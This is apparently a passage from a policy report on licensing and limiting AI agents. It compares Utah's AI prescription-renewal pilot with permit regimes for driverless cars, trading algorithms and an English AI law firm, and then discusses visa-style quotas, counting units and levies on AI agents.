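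The state's main reason is good for phase one, but it won't apply once the system sends prescriptions by itself. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made this point in May, writing that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous." The state can reply that it will allow this only after the system has done well. The strength of that reply depends on the pass mark, and Doctronic's agreement doesn't set one.

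The clinical dispute was about what patient information the system has. A patient's full health record might show that her kidneys have weakened since her last metformin prescription, while a record of filled prescriptions would not. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record or give the patient a free telehealth visit, but chose instead to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record why patients decline (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

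The office argued that ordinary care often falls short of the stricter standard. Clinicians approve batches of refill requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills based on a patient's pharmacy record. A strict rule would also shut out some people who have no regular doctor, a group that includes 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate. These points are fair, but the office also conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have. An emergency refill covers a gap until the patient reaches a doctor, while Doctronic's system may replace several contacts with a doctor.

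Board members were clearly right about some of the drugs. The state had said that clinical experts vetted the list before launch, but members of the medical and pharmacy boards then criticized the inclusion of heart-rhythm drugs, blood thinners, steroids and diuretics. The office agreed to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and later removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit at about 90 days and current lab results on file. The memo containing that proposal also describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with asking for current lab results. Consulting the boards before launch would probably have caught these problems.

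The two sides now work together more. In June, the Utah Medical Board heard from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose guidance treats AI as a tool that assists a clinician and does not cover autonomous use. One member, the physician assistant James Sutton, objected that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it. The board and the office then set up a joint working group to comment on proposals, and the office asked the board for help with about 40 of them. It also asked the board to consider permanent arrangements. One of these, federally evaluated training followed by a "digital residency," resembles the national licensing proposals.

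Opponents outside Utah still want the pilots stopped. In a July 30 letter that Public Citizen published, 11 organizations asked the federation to have state boards oppose AI renewals until further review.

### Washington's silence and the end of the first term

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it does not plan to intervene in the pilots, although federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. If the Associated Press is right about the law, the pilots depend on the FDA's continued restraint, which new leadership at the agency could end without Utah's consent. The Healthy Technology Act would give AI prescribing a stronger legal basis, but Congress is unlikely to pass it.

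Other states are creating similar programs. The Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026) counted four states that, as of June, had laws letting companies test health care AI under relaxed rules: Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah. Seven more had bills pending. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company has also talked to regulators in Arizona.

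Doctronic's permission in Utah may already have ended. The state and the company signed their 12-month agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025, and the launch came in January, more than two months into the term. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, although the office now says that participants may receive two. An extension is not automatic, and as of early December 2026 no public decision is known. If the office did not grant one, the division's promise has lapsed, and a Doctronic system that authorized renewals would again risk enforcement for unlicensed practice.

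## How permits work for self-driving cars, trading algorithms and AI law firms

Driverless cars already show what happens when a permitted system fails and loses its permission, while Utah's prescribing pilots are too new to show this. Stock markets have supervised trading algorithms for years, and in 2025 an English regulator authorized a law firm built around an AI system. The table compares these regimes on the same four questions.

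| | Who holds the permit | What the holder must show | What it must report or record | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, California | The manufacturer | Test miles, a safety case and the means to pay damages | Crashes, stalled cars, system failures and miles driven | The state restricts, suspends or revokes the permit |
| Driverless cars, Britain | The company that answers for the driving | That the car drives safely and legally with nobody watching the road | Safety information, with criminal penalties for hiding it | The government suspends or withdraws the authorization |
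| Trading, European Union | The investment firm | Tested algorithms, trading limits and a way to cancel every order | Orders, and the algorithm behind each one | The regulator restricts the firm or withdraws its authorization |
| Trading, United States | The person who designs or supervises the algorithm, besides the firm | A pass in an exam for traders | The firm keeps the order records | The regulator suspends or bars the person |
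| Retail trading, India | The broker, for each registered algorithm | Approval from the stock exchange | Orders tagged with the algorithm's identifier | The exchange blocks the identifier |
| Garfield.Law, England | The law firm | Checks on quality, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | Serious breaches, as for any law firm | The regulator adds conditions, revokes the authorization or closes the firm |

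### California's stages

To sell driverless rides in California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for the car to drive itself on public roads, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers in it.

California's DMV rewrote its rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for a deployment permit (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. The company also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

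The CPUC has its own stages, and only its deployment programs allow fares. In spring 2026, the robotaxi company Nuro had a DMV permit to test without a driver and a CPUC permit to carry passengers with a driver, but it could not yet charge for rides, according to Awan (2026). Getting approval from both agencies also takes longer. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the state, got the CPUC's approval in August 2026 for areas that the DMV had approved the year before.

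A deployment permit covers an "operational design domain", which specifies where, when and in what conditions the cars may drive themselves. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the manufacturer must certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. It has to apply again, and usually test for another 25,000 miles, before it adds an area or a type of road or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Software updates aren't on the list of changes that need a new application, so Waymo can replace the software that drives its cars without the DMV's approval.

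This is the opposite of the compromise suggested earlier for AI agents, in which each new version of a model needs a new test. California's choice lets companies fix known faults quickly, but it leaves manufacturers to test their own updates, and the permit has no expiry date that would require another review.

### What 50,000 miles can prove

If a company's cars drove 50,000 miles without a death, their true death rate could still be as high as 6,000 per 100 million miles, by the 3/n rule for 95% confidence. The rate for American drivers is about 1.2. To show with the same confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*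 (2026).

Minor crashes are more common than deaths, so a regulator can get useful evidence from them much sooner. Still, the entry test can only screen out bad systems, and the DMV has to learn most of what it learns about safety after it issues the permit. Until 2026 its rules were poorly suited to that, because the state required companies to report crashes during testing but not once they had a deployment permit, although federal rules still required reports.

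The new rules require companies to report crashes at every stage, along with miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations", meaning cars stuck in a traffic lane until a person moves them. Previously the DMV heard about stuck cars only from social media and the news. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and Waymo left one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

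The DMV also dropped "disengagements", its count of how often a test car's self-driving mode had to be switched off. A company could improve that number by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over. A regulator that counted how often an AI agent hands a case to a human would have the same problem.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, expand its paid service in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It wanted something milder, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

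On October 2, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked to a stop. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath and traveled about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023).

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned from another government agency that the car had then moved again. They asked for the full video, received it on October 13, and suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the danger from the cars and the misrepresentation of safety information as separate grounds for the suspension.

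The crash happened under Cruise's deployment permit, but the DMV suspended its driverless testing permit too, reasoning that the test cars might make the same mistake. Cars that run the same software share its errors, as do copies of an AI agent, so one crash can be evidence about a whole fleet.

The suspension had no end date. Cruise could return once it showed it had corrected the deficiencies. It could also ask for a hearing, but doing so would not pause the suspension. Cruise also lost its permission to carry passengers, because the CPUC automatically suspends a carrier that loses its DMV permit. It kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The Assembly's account calls this a revocation, and in practice it was one, because Cruise never regained permission to run without a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024. The suspension was probably not the only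 reason, since the service had also been losing a great deal of money.

The DMV issued its order 22 days after the crash, and for much of that time it relied on a video that Cruise had cut short. It discovered the omission because another agency knew more. That kind of luck is more likely after a crash on a city street, with witnesses, police and an ambulance, than when something goes wrong in a company's accounts. A regulator of AI agents would often have only the deployer's logs, so it should have a right to the complete logs from the start.

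### Taking away the freeway

The 2026 rules gave the DMV the milder powers it had lacked with Cruise. It can now reduce the size of a company's fleet, bar its cars from an area or a type of road, limit its operating hours, or require safety drivers again. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately. The company can then get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

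The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo continued its service on ordinary streets but also paused its freeway rides in other states.

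This was better than a full suspension. Waymo claims its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and even if that figure is too high, there was little reason to take them off ordinary streets because of a fault with construction zones on freeways. An authority that permits AI agents by task could do the same. If an agent renewed prescriptions for allergy pills well but for blood thinners badly, it would lose only its permission to renew blood thinners.

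The process for letting Waymo back on freeways is less convincing. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of problems with construction zones, then resumed them in late July after updating its software. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the November incidents happened despite the update. Waymo must now give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV would learn more by setting up its own construction zone on a closed road and testing the cars there.

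The CPUC's earlier decisions also set no clear procedure for reinstating a carrier after the DMV does, according to the commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September. The proposal would let staff handle most cases once the carrier documents that it has fixed the problem. The commission could vote on it from October 8, but no vote is known as of early December. Any regime that requires two permits for an AI agent should set a procedure for reinstating both before the first suspension.

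### A ticket with no driver

For years, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car ran a red light. Since July 1, 2026, DMV rules have let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

The officer leaves the notice in the car, with the registration papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may not find out about a notice unless the company reports it. A company that fails to report one can lose its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026).

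The notice carries no set penalty either. A human driver pays a fine and loses their license after enough violations, but the California State Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a newer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

### Britain names the driver in law

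Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with the missing driver by requiring every authorized self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the car drives itself. The company must be of good repute, have enough money, and be able to do the job. The car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The government must write safety principles aimed at making such cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver.

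If a person sits at the wheel while the car drives itself, the Act calls them the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for how it drives. They must still insure the car and take over when it properly signals them to. If nobody in the car has that role, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey.

The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information that bears on safety, and prosecutors can charge a manager whom the company has nominated as well. Government inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. Cruise lost its permits for giving an incomplete account, but under a law like this a nominated manager would also have risked a criminal record. The threat of prosecuting a manager could be worth copying for AI agents, because a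 developer with a dozen permits might not worry much about losing one.

Most of the British regime is not yet in force. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full regime running in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit for passenger services. California's rules have therefore been tested far more in practice.

### Who answers for a trading algorithm

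The European Union regulates trading algorithms mainly through the firms that use them. Under its markets directive, MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, an investment firm must tell its regulator and the exchange that it trades by algorithm, but it doesn't need the regulator's approval for each new algorithm.

The firm itself carries out the detailed duties. Staff must test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must approve its release. The firm then launches it with limits, such as a cap on the number and value of its orders. The firm must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. A substantial update needs the same testing and approval. The firm must also review its systems every year, and the regulator can demand a description of its strategies.

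Knight Capital, an American broker, showed in August 2012 why such limits matter. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server began sending orders by mistake. In about 45 minutes, the firm made millions of trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost about $460 million. No regulator could have revoked a permit that quickly, so the firm needed its own limits and a way to switch the system off, as does an AI agent that can move money.

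The United States also requires permits for people. Since January 2017, anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades stocks has had to register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Those who supervise that work day to day must register too. Both groups take the same exam as human traders, the Series 57. FINRA did not intend the rule to cover every programmer who works on the code.

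The exam makes it harder for a designer to claim ignorance of the rules on market manipulation. Passing it is weak evidence that the algorithm works, and the exam probably wouldn't have prevented Knight's loss, which came from a botched installation. A similar rule for AI agents would require the engineer behind a bookkeeping agent to know accounting rules. This would be sensible and inexpensive, but it wouldn't test the agent itself. The rule would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developers would have to take exams in every field where someone might use it.

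India comes closest to a permit for the software itself. The Securities and Exchange Board of India issued a framework in February 2025 that requires brokers to get an exchange's permission for the algorithms they offer to retail investors. Each order carries an exchange-issued identifier. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them through a broker if they send more than 10 orders a second. After several delays, the rules became binding on all brokers on April 1, 2026.

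The framework treats algorithms differently depending on whether users can see how they work. If the logic is hidden, the provider must register as a research analyst, keep a report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. This is much stricter than California's treatment of software updates. Under the framework's standard, almost every AI agent has hidden logic, and its developer would have to register it again with every new model.

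India's exchanges can enforce this because every order has to pass through them. If an exchange sees a problem, it can block one identifier without affecting the broker's other customers. The broker is still responsible to the client.

### An AI law firm in England

Garfield.Law helps small businesses in England and Wales recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. A plumber with an unpaid £900 invoice uploads it, and the AI system drafts a reminder, then a formal demand, then the court papers. At launch, a polite reminder cost £2. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most English law firms, announced in May 2025 that it had authorized the firm.

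The firm holds an ordinary law firm's authorization, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. The SRA wanted to know how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's system can't propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. It takes a step only when the client approves it. Philip Young, a solicitor and co-founder, planned to check every output at first and only samples later, much as Utah's pilots do. Unlike Utah, the SRA hasn't published a numerical threshold that the system must reach before the checks become lighter.

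English law made this easier than it would be in most places. It reserves only a few legal activities, such as conducting litigation and arguing in court, for authorized people. General legal advice isn't reserved, so a company can sell AI legal advice without authorization. Garfield needed authorization because it takes clients through court claims. Authorization also brings a solicitor's duties and compulsory insurance, which clients may value.

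In the United States, giving legal advice to a client usually counts as practicing law, which a company that isn't a law firm can't do. Most states also bar nonlawyers from owning law firms. Lawyers in those states could set up a firm like Garfield and take responsibility for its work, but a software company couldn't own it. Arizona has allowed outside owners since 2021, provided the firm gets a license and appoints a lawyer responsible for compliance.

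The American bans have been weaker than they look. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and leases, was practicing law without a license. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the definition of practicing law to exempt software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling. The exemption did not require the software to pass any test.

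The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. In a settlement finalized in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making claims it couldn't support. The case was about advertising, so a company that sold the same service with more modest claims might have avoided it. England gives such a company a way to qualify, but most American states don't, so the company has to use a disclaimer or risk a lawsuit.

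### Where general-purpose agents differ

In all these cases a company or a person is responsible for the software. Even in India, where each algorithm has its own identifier, the exchange deals with the broker. This strongly supports giving an AI agent's permit to its deployer, as suggested earlier, and naming an individual as well.

The cases give less support to the idea that a permit must be narrow. California's permits and Garfield's service are narrow, but a European trading firm can start a new strategy without asking for permission. Regulators can tolerate that because the firm has money at stake, the exchange sees every order, and the firm can stop trading in seconds. A broad permit for an AI agent might be acceptable with equally good controls, though few occupations have anything like an exchange.

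Incident data matters much more in driving and trading than in law. The SRA hears about serious breaches and complaints, but a client whose firm missed a good argument may never find out. Most of the work people want AI agents to do, such as advising clients or preparing reports, is more like law in this respect.

Driving and trading also have natural units for measuring errors. Regulators can compare crashes per million miles between Waymo and human drivers, or bad orders per million between two brokers. "Errors per thousand tasks" means little when the tasks differ as much as a birthday message and a merger agreement. An authority would have to define the unit separately for each occupation, which is one practical argument for permits by task.

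A car can also be built so that it won't drive itself outside an approved area. Developers can tell a general-purpose agent to refuse legal work, but it can still do the work, and a user may get around the instruction by describing the task differently. Suppose an English home-care company tells such an agent to recover an unpaid £800 bill and invest the money. The agent writes the demand, fills in the court form, and later sends a broker an order for shares. The broker can check the order and refuse it. The court has no particular reason to ask who wrote the claim, because it looks like any other claim in a company's own name, which a company may bring without a lawyer.

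## Limiting numbers with visa-style quotas, sponsors and levies

Anyone who meets the standard can get a license, but a government can refuse a work visa to a qualified worker because the year's quota is full. An employer usually has to sponsor the worker too, and may have to look for local staff first, pay a fee, and reapply when the visa expires. A government that wants to protect bookkeepers' jobs from AI agents, as well as protect clients from bad bookkeeping, would need some of these extra conditions.

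### How work visas ration places

The H-1B is the main US visa for foreigners in specialized jobs, which usually require a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 with advanced degrees from American universities. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, reports that employers submitted 211,600 registrations for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and that both quotas were full by July. Each registration costs $215, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced*.

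The government used to select visa registrations by random lottery. It now gives extra entries to better-paid jobs, and only 17.7 percent of the registrations it selected this year were for jobs at the lowest wage level.

Most H-1B employers don't have to look for an American first, but they must pay at least the going wage. The H-2 visas, for seasonal and other temporary work, have a labor-market test. The employer must advertise the job in the United States, and the Department of Labor must certify that too few Americans are available and that hiring foreigners won't lower local wages.

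Singapore caps foreign workers at each firm rather than nationally. Lower- and mid-skilled foreigners may make up at most 35 percent of a company's workforce in services, 60 percent in manufacturing and about 83 percent in construction. The company also pays a monthly levy for each foreign worker, and the levy rises as the company nears its limit. In 2025 a services firm paid S$450 a month for a basic-skilled worker within the first 10 percent of its workforce and S$800 for one above 25 percent.

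| | H-1B, United States | H-2, United States | Work permit for services, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 85,000 new workers a year, with exemptions for universities and some nonprofits | None for farm work; 66,000 a year for other temporary work, plus any the government adds | 35 percent of the firm's workforce |
| Labor-market test | Usually none | The employer must first try to hire Americans | None |
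| Charge to the sponsor | $215 to register, plus filing fees | Filing fees; farm employers also provide housing | S$300 to S$800 a month per worker |
| Term | Three years, usually renewable to six | Up to one year, renewable to three | Up to two years, renewable |

Singapore's rule lets a firm hire more foreign workers if it employs more locals. Some firms have put Singaporeans who do no work on the payroll. Partly to discourage this, the government counts a local employee in full only if they earn at least a minimum salary. A quota on AI agents that depended on a firm's human headcount would tempt firms to do the same.

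The United States has also tried to ration by price. In September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation imposing a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B workers from abroad. A federal judge ruled for 20 states that challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026), and in July 2026 an appeals court refused to pause the ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump renewed the blocked fee that September. Separately, the Department of Homeland Security has proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, to help cover the cost of running the immigration system (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). A government that wanted to charge heavily for AI permits would be less vulnerable to legal challenge if its legislature had set the levy.

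### Harari's immigrants

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known comparison between AI and immigration at Davos in January 2026. He predicted that countries would soon face millions of AI immigrants that "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said they would take jobs, change cultures and be loyal to a company or government overseas.

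Harari ended the speech by asking leaders whether they would recognize AIs as legal persons, able to own property and file lawsuits, and, if not, how they would prevent it. He didn't propose a visa. Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* criticizes him for wanting a ban without offering an alternative. A work permit can be issued whether or not AIs are legal persons, because the deployer can hold it, as a broker does for a trading algorithm.

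The comparison with work visas helps explain what a quota is, but agents differ from foreign workers in important ways. Unlike an agent, a foreign nurse can work only one shift at a time and can be counted at the border. The nurse also rents a flat and buys groceries, which gives other people work, while an agent's pay goes to its developer and a data center, perhaps in another country. Permits are easier to justify for AI in one respect, because tying a person to one employer gives that employer a great deal of power over them, while tying an agent to one deployer wrongs nobody.

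### Caps and levies that people have proposed

As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have worked out a work-permit scheme for AI agents with a quota for each sector. The closest is "Plan A" by Larsen and colleagues, described in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Countries would confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap the total production of robots and computing power. Governments would auction permits to build within the cap, companies could trade them, and the public would receive the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

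*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats the plan as a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. This tax would be harder to evade than most because companies would have to buy the permit before they built anything. But a permit to build computing power doesn't restrict what the computers are used for, whether drafting wills or designing drugs. The plan would limit the total amount of AI work, and bookkeepers, for example, couldn't know in advance whether that would include their own work. The auction might even hurt well-paid occupations, since a company will bid most where an agent saves it the most in wages.

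Levies are much further along. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists, among other options, a robot tax on employers and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually bill customers. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). A bill in Congress would tax tokens to pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). None of these levies is a sector permit, because they apply whatever the agent does. A legislature could make one part of a permit by varying the rate by occupation, as Singapore does.

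### Counting agents

Suppose a government copied Singapore's rule for services, so that AI agents could make up at most 35 percent of a firm's workforce. With the ceiling written as a share q, a firm with H people could run up to H × q / (1 − q) agents. An insurance claims company with 65 people could run 35 agents, since 35 is 35 percent of the combined workforce of 100.

The formula gives the company a reason to keep its staff. If it laid off 20 people, the remaining 45 would entitle it to only 24 agents. But the formula is harsh on the smallest firms, because someone who works alone would be entitled to 0.54 of an agent, which rounds down to none.

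All of this assumes agreement on what counts as one agent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that a single successful agent can work in many jobs simultaneously, so the authority might count running copies. If each copy works around the clock and does in one hour what takes a person five, it does 840 hours of human work a week, as much as 21 people on 40-hour weeks. The company's 35 copies would then do the work of 735 people. With 65 human workers, the company would meet a 35 percent cap even though AI did 92 percent of its work.

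The authority could count something else. The table works out what the same cap would allow under four units.

| Unit | The company's quota | Human workers it equals | AI's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 35 copies | 735 | 92 percent |
| Hours of human work replaced | 1,400 hours a week | 35 | 35 percent |
| Computing used | 2.8 billion tokens a week | 35 at first, 140 after an upgrade | 35 percent, then 68 percent |
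| Revenue | $3.5 million of $10 million a year | 350 | 84 percent |

The third row assumes that when the authority sets the quota, an agent needs two million tokens to replace an hour of human work, and that a later model needs a quarter as many. The fourth assumes that the company charges $1,000 for a job done by a person and $100 for the same job done by an agent. The company earns $6.5 million from 6,500 jobs done by people and $3.5 million from 35,000 done by agents.

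Copies are the worst unit to count, because the deployer decides how many there are. A company near its limit could give each copy ten times as many cases. It is also unclear whether an agent that sends parts of a task to 50 sub-agents counts as one agent or 51.

A quota on computing is easier to audit because cloud providers already keep billing records, but it loosens every time models become more efficient. It would also reward a company for saving computing by telling its agent not to double-check its work. A quota on revenue would let agents replace more human work the cheaper they are.

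In principle, the quota should be measured in hours of human work replaced, because that is what it is meant to limit. But nobody records how long a person would have taken, and the company filing the estimate would want it to be low. Some of an agent's work also replaces nobody. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* predicts that low costs will create a market for "micro-tasks" that no client would have paid a person to do.

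An authority could avoid part of this problem by publishing standard times, such as 20 minutes for a routine claim, and multiplying them by the number of claims the agents handled. Medicare, the US health program for older people, already pays doctors partly according to standard estimates of how long each procedure takes. The method suits repetitive, countable work, provided the authority keeps the times up to date, but it would not work for an agent with instructions as broad as running the office.

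### What a levy would have to cost

A levy needs a unit too, but setting a levy wrongly does less damage than setting a quota wrongly. A hospital that badly needs one more agent can still get it by paying a levy that is too high, but a quota that is too low can stop it altogether. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a price tends to work better than a quantity limit when the cost of each further unit of restriction rises quickly while the harm it prevents stays about the same. Both conditions probably hold for AI agents, because each additional lost job is about as bad as the one before, and an agent is worth far more to some firms than to others.

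But the levies under discussion are far too small to protect jobs. An employer who pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year also pays $4,590 in federal payroll taxes. Suppose an agent can do the same work for $2,000 worth of tokens. Weinberg's surcharge would add $200, and Amodei's levy would add $60 if the developer passed it on. The employer would still save more than $62,000. Making the agent as expensive as the bookkeeper would take a levy of about 31 times the agent's price.

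The government would also lose money when AI replaces workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that payroll taxes fund programs such as retirement and health care, so displacement cuts revenue for some of the programs that displaced workers need. It favors considering a tax on companies' use of AI, but concedes that the tax would put only a "(small) price" on replacing people. A levy on all AI use makes sense as a source of revenue, and might still raise a lot because it would also fall on work that replaces nobody. Bill Gates wants taxes on robots and tokens to deter companies from replacing people, as Pringle reports in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026), but deterrence would require much higher rates.

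*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* also cites reviews in which the International Monetary Fund and the Brookings Institution prefer broader taxes to a tax on AI alone. The version Brookings leans toward would exempt sales between businesses, so it would miss most agents that replace employees, because businesses buy those agents.

### The case for buying time

The best reason to limit agents that work well is that people change occupations slowly. A 55-year-old bookkeeper can't become a nurse in a few months. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarizes economic models in which a robot tax is worth its cost while displaced workers can't yet move to other sectors. In one of them, Thümmel recommends subsidizing automation when it is new and taxing it later, once it is cheap and inequality is widening. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026)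 finds a case for taxing AI capital once AI lowers cognitive workers' pay so much that they start looking for manual jobs.

These are models, not measurements. The argument from slow adjustment supports only temporary protection, such as a quota that rises on a published schedule, say from 10 percent of the work to 20 and then 35, and ends after ten years. The 55-year-old bookkeeper could keep working until close to retirement, and an 18-year-old would know not to train for the job. A permanent quota would keep attracting young people into work that exists only because of the quota.

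A second argument is that companies may automate too much even by their own standards. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, describes "The AI Layoff Trap" by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every company that sells to workers. Each company therefore automates more than they would all choose together. "The AI Layoff Trap" proposes a tax on automation as the remedy. The argument depends on displaced workers staying out of work long enough to cut their spending, which is another reason to make the limit temporary.

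Quotas could also help the remaining workers in pay talks. An employer that can give agents at most 35 percent of its work can't credibly threaten to replace everyone. A levy doesn't remove that threat unless it is very high.

A more targeted sponsorship rule would refuse permits to companies that have recently laid off people in the same job. US officials are already moving toward such a rule for foreign workers. In September 2026 the Trump administration told agencies to scrutinize H-1B employers that had laid off Americans (Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*). *U.S. Green Card Sponsorship Could Get Harder Under PERM Plan* (2026) describes a proposal that would bar some applications for permanent residence after layoffs. For AI agents, the rule would avoid the problem of counting copies. But a company could evade it by laying off staff and waiting until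 the layoffs no longer counted as recent, or by not replacing people who leave.

### What the layoff figures show

Whether workers need this protection yet is a separate question. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs in the United States to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3 percent of the total.

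The count is based on what companies chose to say. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to tax companies that profit from such layoffs, argues in The American Prospect that they plan to use AI as a justification whether or not it can do the work yet.

The figure also omits graduates whom nobody hired and retiring clerks whose jobs went to agents. Nor does it subtract the jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, though those jobs do little for a laid-off graphic designer. The figure therefore can't establish whether AI has eliminated few jobs or many.

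Companies' explanations for layoffs would become even less reliable if the law used them to set quotas, because companies would stop blaming AI if doing so tightened their sector's quota. New York has asked employers since March 2025 to tick a box on their mass layoff notices if automation was a cause, and few if any did so in the first year. A better trigger for tightening a quota would be employment and pay in the occupation, which companies can't change by rewording an announcement.

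### What happened when governments capped foreign workers

Caps on foreign workers are the closest existing test of quotas on AI agents, and they mostly haven't raised local wages as much as supporters hoped.

In 1964 the United States ended the bracero program, which had brought in nearly half a million Mexican farmworkers a year at its peak. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that farm wages afterward rose no faster in states that had relied heavily on these workers than in states that hadn't. Growers bought machines for crops that could be mechanized, such as tomatoes, and grew less of some crops that couldn't.

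The evidence on H-1B workers is more divided. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied the 2006 and 2007 visa lotteries, which gave some firms an extra worker by chance. The winning firms employed few if any more people in total, which suggests that the foreign worker took a job someone else would have had. A later lottery study by Parag Mahajan and colleagues found that winning firms grew and did not displace American-born graduates. If the first study is right, a cap protects some jobs at the firms it constrains. Neither study gives much reason to expect a cap to raise pay by a large amount across an occupation.

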